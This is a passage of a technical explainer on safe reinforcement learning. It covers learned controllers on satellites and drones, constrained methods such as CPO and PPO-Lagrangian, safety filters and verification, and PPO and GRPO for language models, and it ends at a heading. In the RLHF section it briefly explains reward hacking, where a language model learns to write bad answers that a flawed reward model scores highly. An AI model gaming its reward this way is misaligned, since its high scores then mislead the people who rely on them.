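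The categories can also overlap. If the vision system misjudges a drone's position by 10 centimeters, one network may correct gently and pass through the gate, while another overreacts and crashes. A report could list the crash as a perception error even though a better network would have avoided it. The quadrotor experiments on smooth control suggest this is a real possibility, since networks with similar rewards reacted very differently to small input changes.

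### The common deployment pattern

These systems mostly share a design that keeps unstable training away from the machine. The first part is training in simulation, where a collapse in performance cannot damage the machine. Most teams also vary the simulated physics so that the policy does not depend on one exact model. Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's resistance to rotation by 15 percent, and Bahnam and colleagues varied most of their drone's physical properties by 40 to 50 percent.

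The team then chooses a network and freezes its weights. Kaufmann and colleagues put only the policy network on the drone, so the critic's errors can affect a flight only through what the policy has already learned. The team can still reject a bad choice after further tests. Astrobee's network first had to work in a second simulator and on a robot that floated on air above a granite table. On Interstate 24, the policy received live traffic data before it controlled any signs. Such a test can reveal strange decisions, but not how traffic will respond to them.

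On real machines, a conventional controller often carries out the network's commands. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes humanoid robots whose joints correct their torque about a thousand times a second, which compensates for errors in how the simulation models the motors. Such a controller can correct small errors in how the machine carries out a command, but it will also carry out a bad command accurately. MonoRace is the exception, because its network commands the motors directly.

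Limits on the motors restrict the damage that any command can do. InnoCube's X-axis wheel may turn at no more than 1,500 revolutions per minute. If the wheel and the satellite both start at rest, the satellite's rotation at that limit is

$$\omega_{\text{satellite}} = \frac{I_{\text{wheel}}}{I_{\text{satellite}}}\,\omega_{\text{wheel}} = \frac{0.0000568}{0.0428} \times 1{,}500 \approx 2 \text{ revolutions per minute}$$

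where each $I$ is a moment of inertia, or resistance to a change in rotation. This equals about 12 degrees per second, well below the 20 at which the controller shuts down. No command from the network can get around this limit. The satellite turns more easily about its long axis, so the wheel on that axis has a lower limit of 700 revolutions per minute. Even so, it could produce about 24 degrees per second, and the satellite needs a separate monitor for its rotation speed.

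The last part is a fallback. InnoCube's monitor, called the Safety Cage, can turn off the learned controller and stop all commands to the wheels. It never had to do this during the tests, but Astrobee's fallback was needed and worked.

### What the pattern leaves

Machines that run the same frozen network share any defect in it that the simulator did not reveal. The robotics company Figure runs ten robots on one network and takes this as a sign that the method will scale to thousands, but a rare fault in the network would then be present in thousands of robots.

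Motor limits change how the machine responds, so they can cause problems if the policy was trained without them. InnoCube's first network worked despite limits that were absent from its training. But the earlier one-dimensional experiment, which added filters to a trained controller, showed that such changes can destabilize the control loop.

A fallback is useful only if the machine has a safe state to enter. InnoCube can tumble for a long time without harm because it has solar panels on every long side. Astrobee can hover in place under its standard controller. The controller of a racing drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour cannot simply stop issuing commands. A fallback also depends on its sensors, so an error in the position estimate could trigger it unnecessarily or hide a real problem.

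### How much the records can show

InnoCube's improved network completed 13 maneuvers without a failure, but with so few trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The highway record is far larger, but its 35 million decisions are not independent trials. Decisions made 30 seconds apart often concern the same traffic jam, and people can rarely trace a consequence back to a poor speed limit.

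Unsuccessful projects are also less likely to produce a detailed record. Djebko and colleagues mention HOPAS, an earlier attempt to test a learned attitude controller on a European satellite. Its designers gave the network full control only in simulation and ground tests, so a survey of controllers that reached orbit would leave it out.

Company claims can be even harder to assess. The robot maker Figure reports that its walking controller "consistently delivers robust real-world performance" but does not give the number of hours, trials or falls. It also does not name the training algorithm, so its robots are not evidence for or against PPO. A video of ten robots walking shows that the controller can work, but readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it without knowing the total number of attempts.

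## Can safety limits be built into training?

A trust region limits how much a policy changes in one update, but not what the policy does, so the policy can still reach dangerous behavior through a series of small, permitted steps. With a KL limit of 0.01, the mean of a Gaussian motor command can move by 0.14 standard deviations per update. If a drone always earns more reward for flying faster, 50 updates can move the mean by seven standard deviations. The learning curve may rise smoothly while the drone starts flying too fast to avoid a wall. PPO's clip has the same limitation. To address it, an engineer has to define dangerous behavior separately and use an algorithm that applies this definition during training.

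### Rewards and costs

The standard way to write down such a definition is the constrained MDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. At each step the policy receives a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, and the expected total cost has a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

For example, a robot's reward could be its forward speed, with a cost of 1 for every step in which it touches an obstacle. If the limit is 25 per episode and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the robot may touch obstacles in 2.5 percent of steps on average. The best policy is the fastest one that stays within this limit. The theory usually discounts costs, as in the formula, but most benchmarks add them up without discounting.

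A simpler method is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward, but nobody knows the right weight before training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. The robot incurred huge costs when the weight was 1 and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

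### Constrained Policy Optimization

Their own method, CPO, adds the cost limit to TRPO's update. From each batch, it estimates the gradient of the reward, $g$, and the gradient of the cost, $b$. It extends TRPO's straight-line approximation to the cost and, with $F$ again the Fisher matrix, solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta} \; g^T \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) - d + b^T \Delta\theta \le 0, \quad \frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^T F \Delta\theta \le \delta$$

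If the current cost is 24 and the limit is 25, the step may raise the predicted cost by at most 1. If the cost is 40 and no step inside the trust region can lower it by 15, the problem has no solution. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$\Delta\theta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^T F^{-1} b}} \; F^{-1} b$$

Achiam and colleagues also proved a version, for costs, of the bound on the loss from one TRPO update. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, an exact CPO update can raise the cost to at most $d + 1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost under the old policy. If the new policy's choice adds a tenth of a contact in even one state, the bound for a limit of $d = 25$ is 165. This bound gives no useful guarantee,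 because the discounted total can never exceed 100 when the cost is at most 1 per step. With the same limit, the bound would fall below 100 only if $\epsilon_C$ were below about 0.05.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. With a simple point robot, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. On most tasks, Achiam and colleagues created a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. This almost fully made up for the approximation errors.

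### A penalty that adjusts itself

PPO-Lagrangian is easier to program. It trains the policy to maximize $J - \lambda J_C$, where the penalty weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes after every batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0, \; \lambda + K(J_C - d)\right)$$

With a cost of 40, a limit of 25 and a step size $K$ of 0.05, the weight rises by $0.05 \times (40 - 25) = 0.75$ per update. It keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit.

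This rule tends to make the cost swing around the limit, because the policy needs time to respond. Suppose the cost stays constant at a weight of 5, falls by 1 per update for each unit above 5, and rises by 1 for each unit below. Starting from a cost of 40 and a weight of 5, the cost reaches 25 after about seven updates. By then the weight has climbed to 8.4, so the cost keeps falling, to about 10. By that point the weight is back at 5 and still dropping, so the cost rises again. It returns to 40 about 28 updates after the start, and in this simple model the cycle repeats forever.

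Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed such swings in their own training runs and recognized them from control engineering. The multiplier adds up past errors, as the integral term of a PID controller does, and a controller with only that term often oscillates. They therefore added the other two terms:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0, \; K_P(J_C - d) + K_I I + K_D \max(0, \, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})\right)$$

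$I$ is the running sum of the excess cost, and this sum cannot fall below zero. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost even before the cost reaches the limit. In the example, adding a proportional term with $K_P = 0.5$ brings the cost down to 25 in three updates, and the cost then dips only to about 23 before settling.

In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the swings while keeping returns high. A much larger $K_I$ also removed the swings, but the weight then jumped between extremes and returns were lower.

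A large weight $\lambda$ on the safety cost can destabilize training because it makes the policy gradient larger, and therefore the update too. Stooke and colleagues prevent this by dividing the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$.

Researchers were still working on the oscillation in 2026. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy, the mathematically optimal weight jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the cost crosses the limit. It proposes a smoothed objective so that the weight changes gradually. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. The classic and PID rules are special cases of this method, which the paper tested only in simulation.

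### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing these methods. Three simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five algorithms on 18 of these tasks, with three seeds each and a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They divided every result by that of ordinary PPO, which ignores costs:

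| Algorithm | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

TRPO's trust region did not reduce the cost. The two Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the return. CPO missed the limit on nearly every task, which contradicts the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors on harder tasks. They also left out the learned safety margin, so the comparison may understate what CPO can do.

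PPO learned to make the four-legged robot walk, but PPO-Lagrangian's average return with the same robot was zero. A robot that hardly moves can easily stay within a cost limit, so a low cost is a good result only if the robot also does its task.

### Newer benchmarks

*CRAX* offers a more recent and better-replicated comparison. It has eight tasks at three difficulty levels, again with a limit of 25, and trained most methods with ten seeds for 500 million steps. The table shows results on the easiest level of two tasks, and the share of all 24 task versions in which the average cost stayed below the limit:

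| Method | Pushing: reward | Pushing: cost | Humanoid speed limit: reward | Humanoid speed limit: cost | Versions within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 64.5 | 227.7 | 5,376 | 1,153 | 12% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 26.6 | 17.6 | 2,443 | 12.0 | 96% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 17.2 | 19.9 | 2,416 | 14.3 | 79% |
| P3O | 47.7 | 26.7 | 1,626 | 19.3 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 64.3 | 24.4 | 228 | 3.1 | 83% |

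P3O raises a penalty whenever the safety cost exceeds the limit, and FOCOPS solves nearly the same problem as CPO with a simpler update. No method was best on every task. FOCOPS matched unconstrained PPO's reward on the pushing task with about a tenth of the safety cost, but it barely learned to move the humanoid.

The last column makes some methods look less safe than they were. PPO-Lagrangian failed only once, with an average cost of 25.3, and the PID version's average cost never exceeded 26.5. The PID multiplier's advantage appeared during training instead. On every easy-level task where either multiplier exceeded the limit, the PID multiplier exceeded it by less than the plain one.

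The size of PPO's updates affected how much reward the robots could earn within the cost limit. When the researchers reduced the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 on the pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost stayed just under 25 (24.6 and 24.9). These figures come from three seeds and shorter runs, but two other methods improved by a similar amount. The multiplier kept the policy within the limit at both clip ranges, and the tighter clip helped the policy learn the task.

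Lagrangian methods do not always keep a policy within its cost limit. *SteinGate* (2026) tested PPO and TRPO with a multiplier on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and both remained above the limit. Their reliability on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that they will meet a limit on a new machine.

### Averages can hide disasters

An average cost can hide rare failures, just as an average return can. Suppose a robot touches nothing in 97 of 100 episodes and makes 800 contacts in each of the other three. It averages 24 contacts per episode, which is within the limit of 25.

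Other limits would reject this policy. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some threshold, such as 100. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. For the worst 5 percent of this policy's episodes, it is $3 \times 800 / 5 = 480$, so a CVaR limit of 25 would exclude the policy. This estimate is noisy because it uses only five episodes from a batch of 100. *SteinGate* also makes its limit sensitive to rare high costs, and it kept costs close to the limit in its tests.

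Some failures are unacceptable even when rare. If a crash has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.01 on the average cost per flight permits one crash in 100 flights. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the limit for such failures should be zero, and they explain why existing methods work poorly with that limit. The cost can never fall below zero, so a Lagrange multiplier can only rise. CPO spends much of its training in recovery steps that ignore the reward.

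Their method requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction, usually 75 percent, of the largest cost reduction possible inside the trust region. The rest of the step can be used to increase reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that an idealized version converges to zero cost and the highest reward possible at that cost.

They compared it with ten other methods on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, using five seeds and a limit of zero. These are some of the results for a point robot that has to reach goals among many hazards:

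| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |

SB-TRPO offered a good compromise, but about a third of its episodes still included a violation. Its average cost of 18 would have met the usual limit of 25, which shows that an average can look acceptable even when many episodes are unsafe. No method was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend extra safeguards after deployment.

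### Violations while learning

A method that meets the limit at the end of training may still have been unsafe earlier in training. In *CRAX*, every constrained method in the table except FOCOPS exceeded the humanoid's limit during training, although all of them met it at the end. P3O's cost averaged more than 25 above the limit over the whole run.

An agent that stayed within its safety limit throughout training could still commit many violations. In Safety Gym, a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 permits 250,000 in a run of 10 million. Ray and colleagues consider violations during training partly unavoidable for methods without a replay buffer, which have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

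Wagner and colleagues argue that training can take place in simulation, where violations do no harm, and that only the final policy has to be safe. The racing drone and spacecraft teams worked this way. This argument doesn't hold for robots that learn on real hardware, and OpenAI developed Safety Gym because it expected such training to become more common. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) instead adds a safety filter, which changes unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, and finds that this can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training.

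### What the cost leaves out

A constrained policy avoids only what the cost function measures. One Safety Gym task places a fragile vase in the robot's path but assigns no cost to hitting it, so a policy could knock it over in every episode and still have a perfect safety score. A drone policy whose cost function counts only collisions could overheat the motors with jerky commands. An engineer could add a cost for jerky commands or for large errors in rotation rate, but would need to anticipate the problem first.

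Critics object that constraints only replace the problem of designing a reward with that of designing a cost. Ray and colleagues respond that algorithms can learn costs from human judgments, just as they learn rewards. They also expect costs to transfer better between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. This is a reasonable argument for keeping costs separate from rewards, but the researchers offer it as a conjecture, and their experiments use only hand-written costs.

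## Can unsafe actions be blocked or ruled out after training?

A policy trained under a cost limit can still choose a dangerous action, because the limit usually applies to an average. An engineer can add a safety filter, which checks each action at run time and changes any that would lead to an unsafe state. Other methods prove properties of the controller itself, for example that it returns the machine to its target from every state in some region. All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about the machine, and some of those assumptions are often false for a real robot.

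### A cart approaching a wall

Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the machine's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the chosen action and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge of the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts inside stays inside.

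Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined such conditions with performance goals in a quadratic program, an optimization problem that a computer can solve at every control step. A safety filter uses the program to find the smallest change to the policy's action:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

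Suppose a cart is rolling toward a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 meter per second squared. At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ meters to stop, so at distance $d$ it can avoid the wall only if $v^2 \le 2d$. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the matching function for a car approaching a wall:

$$h = 2d - v^2$$

The safe set excludes some states in which the car has not yet crashed. In their example, a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from the wall has not crashed but can no longer stop in time.

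If the cart accelerates at rate $u$, then $\dot h = -2v - 2vu$. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter's condition becomes

$$u \le \frac{2d - v^2}{2v} - 1$$

Suppose the cart is moving at 2 meters per second and the policy asks for an acceleration of 0.5:

| Distance to the wall | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 m | 0 | 0 |
| 3 m | −0.5 | −0.5 |
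| 2 m | −1 | −1 (full braking) |

A simpler barrier function can be wrong for the same cart. If the engineer sets $h = d$ and treats speed as the action, which assumes that the cart can change speed instantly, the filter permits any speed up to $d$. At 4 meters it would allow 4 meters per second, but the cart would need 8 meters to stop.

The quadratic program may have no solution once an engineer adds the motor limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives ways to check in advance where a solution exists, but only for linear systems.

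### Switching to a backup controller

A simpler filter lets the policy act until the last safe moment, then switches to a backup controller that engineers have verified. For the cart, the backup is full braking. If the cart is moving at 2 meters per second, the policy keeps control until the cart is 2 meters plus a margin from the wall. The barrier filter would start to reduce the requested acceleration at 5 meters, so it intervenes earlier but more gently.

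Engineers then have to verify only the backup controller and the switching rule. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't need to repeat this verification when they change the main controller, which is useful if that controller is a neural network they retrain often.

The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

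The switching rule requires a way to tell which states are safe. Engineers can compute the set of safe states in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this scales poorly to complex machines. Alternatively, the filter can simulate the backup maneuver from the current state at every step. It checks that the maneuver avoids danger and ends somewhere the machine can remain, such as a parked position for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. The simulation may be less accurate for longer maneuvers.

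### Policies trained without the filter

A filter changes how the machine responds to the policy's actions, so it can make a policy perform worse, as signal filters did in the earlier one-dimensional problem. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured this with PPO policies flying a simulated drone in a figure eight. The permitted area was slightly smaller than the figure, so the policy and the filter were bound to conflict. The filter used a model to predict the flight a short way ahead and made the smallest correction that kept the drone within its limits.

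Policies trained without the filter averaged a return of 222.1 out of a possible 250, which fell to 200.2 when the researchers added the filter afterward. Part of the problem was chattering, in which the filter repeatedly stops the policy from crossing a limit, so the commands oscillate. Policies trained with the filter and a penalty for each correction averaged 214.1 and changed their commands less than half as fast, but their return fell to 31.2 without the filter.

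On a real drone, the average return over five flights rose from 263.5 to 316.1 when training included the filter. But a policy trained with only a penalty for breaking the limits reached 311.7 when the filter was added after training, and its commands were smoother. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the filter during training.

A filter can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose a policy steers straight toward a goal behind a round pillar. The smallest safe correction removes the forward motion but adds no sideways motion, so the robot comes to rest in front of the pillar. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyzes such unwanted resting points, as well as endless cycles and trajectories that grow without bound.

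*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that filtering need not reduce long-run performance if the policy is trained and deployed with a perfect filter. A perfect filter changes an action only if it would take the machine out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The best policy under such a filter gets as much reward as the best safe policy, even if the reward has no term for safety. The barrier filter on the cart is not perfect in this sense, because it intervenes while the cart could still stop easily.

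*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) and *FAITH* (2026) also train policies through a filter without adding safety terms to the reward. The filter in *FAITH* is a trained network, so its protection depends on how well the network has learned.

### Training with a filter and removing it

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid with PPO so that it would not need a filter at run time. The method filtered every action during training and reduced the reward when the policy proposed an unsafe one. With a single barrier condition, a short formula gives the smallest correction, which avoids solving an optimization problem at each of millions of steps.

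They first tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts:

| Used in training | Success with the filter at run time | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Training with the filter alone gave the policy no incentive to avoid unsafe actions, because the filter corrected them without penalty. When the filter was removed, nearly all of the success came from the safety reward. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 percent is small enough to be due to chance, but it grew to 91.7 versus 87.6 percent when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion.

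For stairs, the barrier function was the horizontal distance between the humanoid's swinging foot and the next riser. The trained robot climbed steps 30 centimeters high with no filter and no view of the stairs. When trained without the barrier terms, the robot caught its feet and stumbled. The robot trained with them also climbed concrete stairs outdoors, but Yang and colleagues do not give a failure rate for repeated climbs.

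Their theorem covers much less than these tests. It concerns a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity in time steps of length $\Delta t$, with a safe controller choosing the velocity:

$$h_k \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k h_0 - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\Delta t}$$

Here $h_k$ is the barrier value after $k$ steps. The last term is the error from treating the barrier function as a straight line during each step, and it approaches zero as the steps get shorter. The theorem justifies using the simple formula in a simulator with short time steps, but it does not cover the humanoid's full dynamics or the network's behavior after the filter is removed.

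### Learning inside a stable region

A barrier function keeps a machine out of danger but does not guarantee that it reaches its target. To prove that the machine will get there, control engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every step lowers this value, the machine eventually settles at the target. The region of attraction is the set of states from which this happens.

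Suppose the correction is limited to a size of 1 in the earlier machine, whose deviation doubles at every step unless corrected. The controller cancels the deviation if it can, and otherwise corrects as much as possible. A deviation of 0.9 then shrinks to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, while a deviation of 1.1 grows to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8. The squared deviation is a Lyapunov function for this controller only when the deviation is below 1, and no controller with the same limit can recover from a deviation above 1.

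*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that learns only inside a region certified as stable. It starts with a policy known to be stable close to the target and a statistical model that gives a margin of error for each prediction. The algorithm certifies a region in which a Lyapunov function falls even under the worst prediction within that margin. It then tries the actions it is least certain about among those that keep the machine inside the region. The new data shrink the margins, which lets the algorithm improve the policy and certify a larger region.

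The certified region lies inside the true region of attraction with high probability. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, reliable margins of error and a known Lyapunov function. In a simulation, the method trained a small network to balance a pendulum without letting it fall. To speed up learning, the researchers used narrower margins of error than the theory requires, which hold for each state separately but not for all states at once.

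The algorithm checks the condition on a grid of states, so it is hard to scale to systems with many variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 points to cover its angle and speed, and the racing drone would need $10^{26}$ to cover its 13 state variables.

### Rewarding contraction

Contraction-aware reinforcement learning, or CARL, avoids the grid by building stability into the reward. A controller is contracting if the gap between the machine's actual path and its planned path shrinks exponentially, when measured with a suitable metric $M$. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, train one network to produce the metric and use PPO to train a policy with the reward

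$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^T M e}$$

where $e$ is the tracking error. They prove that the best possible policy for this reward brings the error to zero with any discount factor between 0 and 1, provided that at least one contracting policy exists. A low discount factor made the best policy unstable in the first section's example, but that example penalized control effort, and CARL's reward does not.

They also prove that the error shrinks exponentially if the discount factor is below $e^{2\tilde\lambda\Delta t} - 1$, where $\tilde\lambda$ is a contraction rate. At the paper's target rate of 0.5 per second and ten decisions a second, this limit is at most 0.105. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which the proof does not cover, though the error may still shrink exponentially at that value. Neither theorem shows that PPO finds the best policy.

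The tests are therefore the main evidence for the trained controllers. On a simulated vertical-takeoff aircraft, CARL's accumulated tracking error was 7.49, compared with 12.7 for plain PPO. On a simulated quadrotor, the errors were too close to separate (5.55 for CARL and 5.84 for plain PPO). On a real wheeled robot, with five runs each, plain PPO jittered noticeably and CARL tracked the path most reliably. Both methods trained the policy with PPO and differed mainly in the metric used in the reward, so the robot result is further evidence that the reward, and not only the optimizer, can cause jitter.

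### Verifying the finished network

Engineers can also try to prove that a frozen network is safe despite sensor errors up to a given size. Reachability analysis starts with all the readings the sensors might give, computes a set that contains every action the network could choose and every state that could follow, and repeats this for each time step. If the set never includes an unsafe state, no error within the limit can cause a failure. The computed set is usually larger than the set of states the system can actually reach, so a safe controller can fail verification.

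In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) pass whole sets of readings through the network during training and penalize the width of the resulting set of actions. This favors networks whose commands change less when a reading changes. For example, an error of ±0.1 in a reading becomes ±0.5 in the command if the command changes by 5 for each unit of change in the reading, but stays at ±0.1 if the command changes by only 1.

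The researchers could verify these networks for sensor errors up to nine times larger than they could for networks with standard training. On a navigation task, one verification program needed 2 seconds for the new network and 423 seconds for the standard one. All four programs they tried could verify the new network, but only two could verify the standard one. Training against individual worst-case errors, a common alternative, did not improve the verified results.

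The method builds on DDPG and TD3, not PPO. The networks had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons. The most robust version flew a simulated drone to its target more slowly. For the one-legged Hopper, the dynamics were too complex for the verification programs, so the researchers could only test the network against simulated attacks.

### When the premises fail

A correct safety proof can fail in practice if the model it relies on is wrong. If the cart's brakes deliver only 0.8 meters per second squared, it needs 2.5 meters to stop from 2 meters per second, and the filter's limit of 2 meters is too short. Engineers can plan for the largest error they expect, but a large margin makes the filter more restrictive. In real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured model errors of up to 0.127 but set the filter's bound at 0.052, because they treated the largest errors as outliers.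 They also let the filter exceed its limits slightly when it could find no other solution. Both choices were practical, but they meant the formal guarantee did not fully apply.

An error in the state estimate has the same effect. If the sensor reads 2.5 meters when the wall is 2 meters away, the filter permits up to 2.24 meters per second, and the cart needs 2.5 meters to stop from that speed. Yang and colleagues give noisy state estimates as a reason to avoid filters on real robots, but a policy without a filter still has to act on the same estimates.

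These two premises probably fail most often, though the evidence comes from only a few projects. Among the deployments described earlier, MonoRace and possibly Astrobee had failures due to errors in position estimates, and InnoCube's simulator left out wheel faults. A filter that relied on the same estimates or models would have had the same errors.

The size of the system usually prevents engineers from obtaining a guarantee in the first place. They can often check actuator limits before deployment, as with the brakes in the cart example, but those limits can change during operation. No filter can correct a rotation with a wheel that has stopped responding, as InnoCube's sometimes did.

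## Do the same failures appear when these methods train language models?

Training language models with PPO and related methods can also collapse. Some of the causes also occur in robotics and games, such as clipping that fails to stop the policy from changing too much. Another cause is a mismatch between the program that generates the text and the program that trains the large language model on it, which assign slightly different probabilities to the same words.

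### Writing as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token gives the next state, so there is no physics to simulate. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one, and training usually does not discount it. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) also describes a simpler view that treats the whole answer as one action. This resembles the earlier two-action problem, but with an enormous number of actions.

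An important early use of PPO here was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. PPO then trains the language model to earn high scores. Because the reward model makes mistakes, the language model may learn to write bad answers that score well, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, RLHF usually penalizes the KL divergence from a reference policy, a fixed earlier version of the model:

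$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, programs usually add the score at the last token and spread the penalty over all the tokens. The penalty for one token is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its current probability divided by its reference probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling a token's current probability adds 0.07 to its penalty.

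### GRPO

GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, replaces PPO's critic with an average. The model writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose one of four answers is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token gets the advantage of the whole answer, so GRPO also discourages the correct steps in a wrong answer. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

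For each token, the objective combines PPO's clipped term with the reference penalty:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}_{i,t} - \beta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $L^{\text{CLIP}}_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for token $t$ of answer $i$, with $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage. GRPO averages this term over the tokens of each answer and then over the $G$ answers. Some versions, such as the one in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), leave out the division by the standard deviation. This choice may matter little, because Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of scaling the advantages in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and all three performed similarly.

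### Two limits with different purposes

People often confuse the two limits in GRPO's formula. The clip guards against overly large updates by comparing the new policy with the one that generated the current batch. The penalty compares the new policy with the reference policy to preserve behavior the model learned earlier.

The clip applies to each batch separately, so ten updates that each stay within a clip range of 0.2 could together raise a token's probability from 1 percent to 6.2 percent. But the reference penalty keeps growing as the policy moves away from the reference model.

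The penalized objective has a known best solution, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward answers:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy writes a flawed answer 1 percent of the time, and the reward model scores it one point above every alternative. The best policy writes that answer 2.7 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.6 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. An excellent answer with the same starting probability and score would give the same numbers, because the penalty depends only on how likely the answer was before.

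### What the reference penalty achieves

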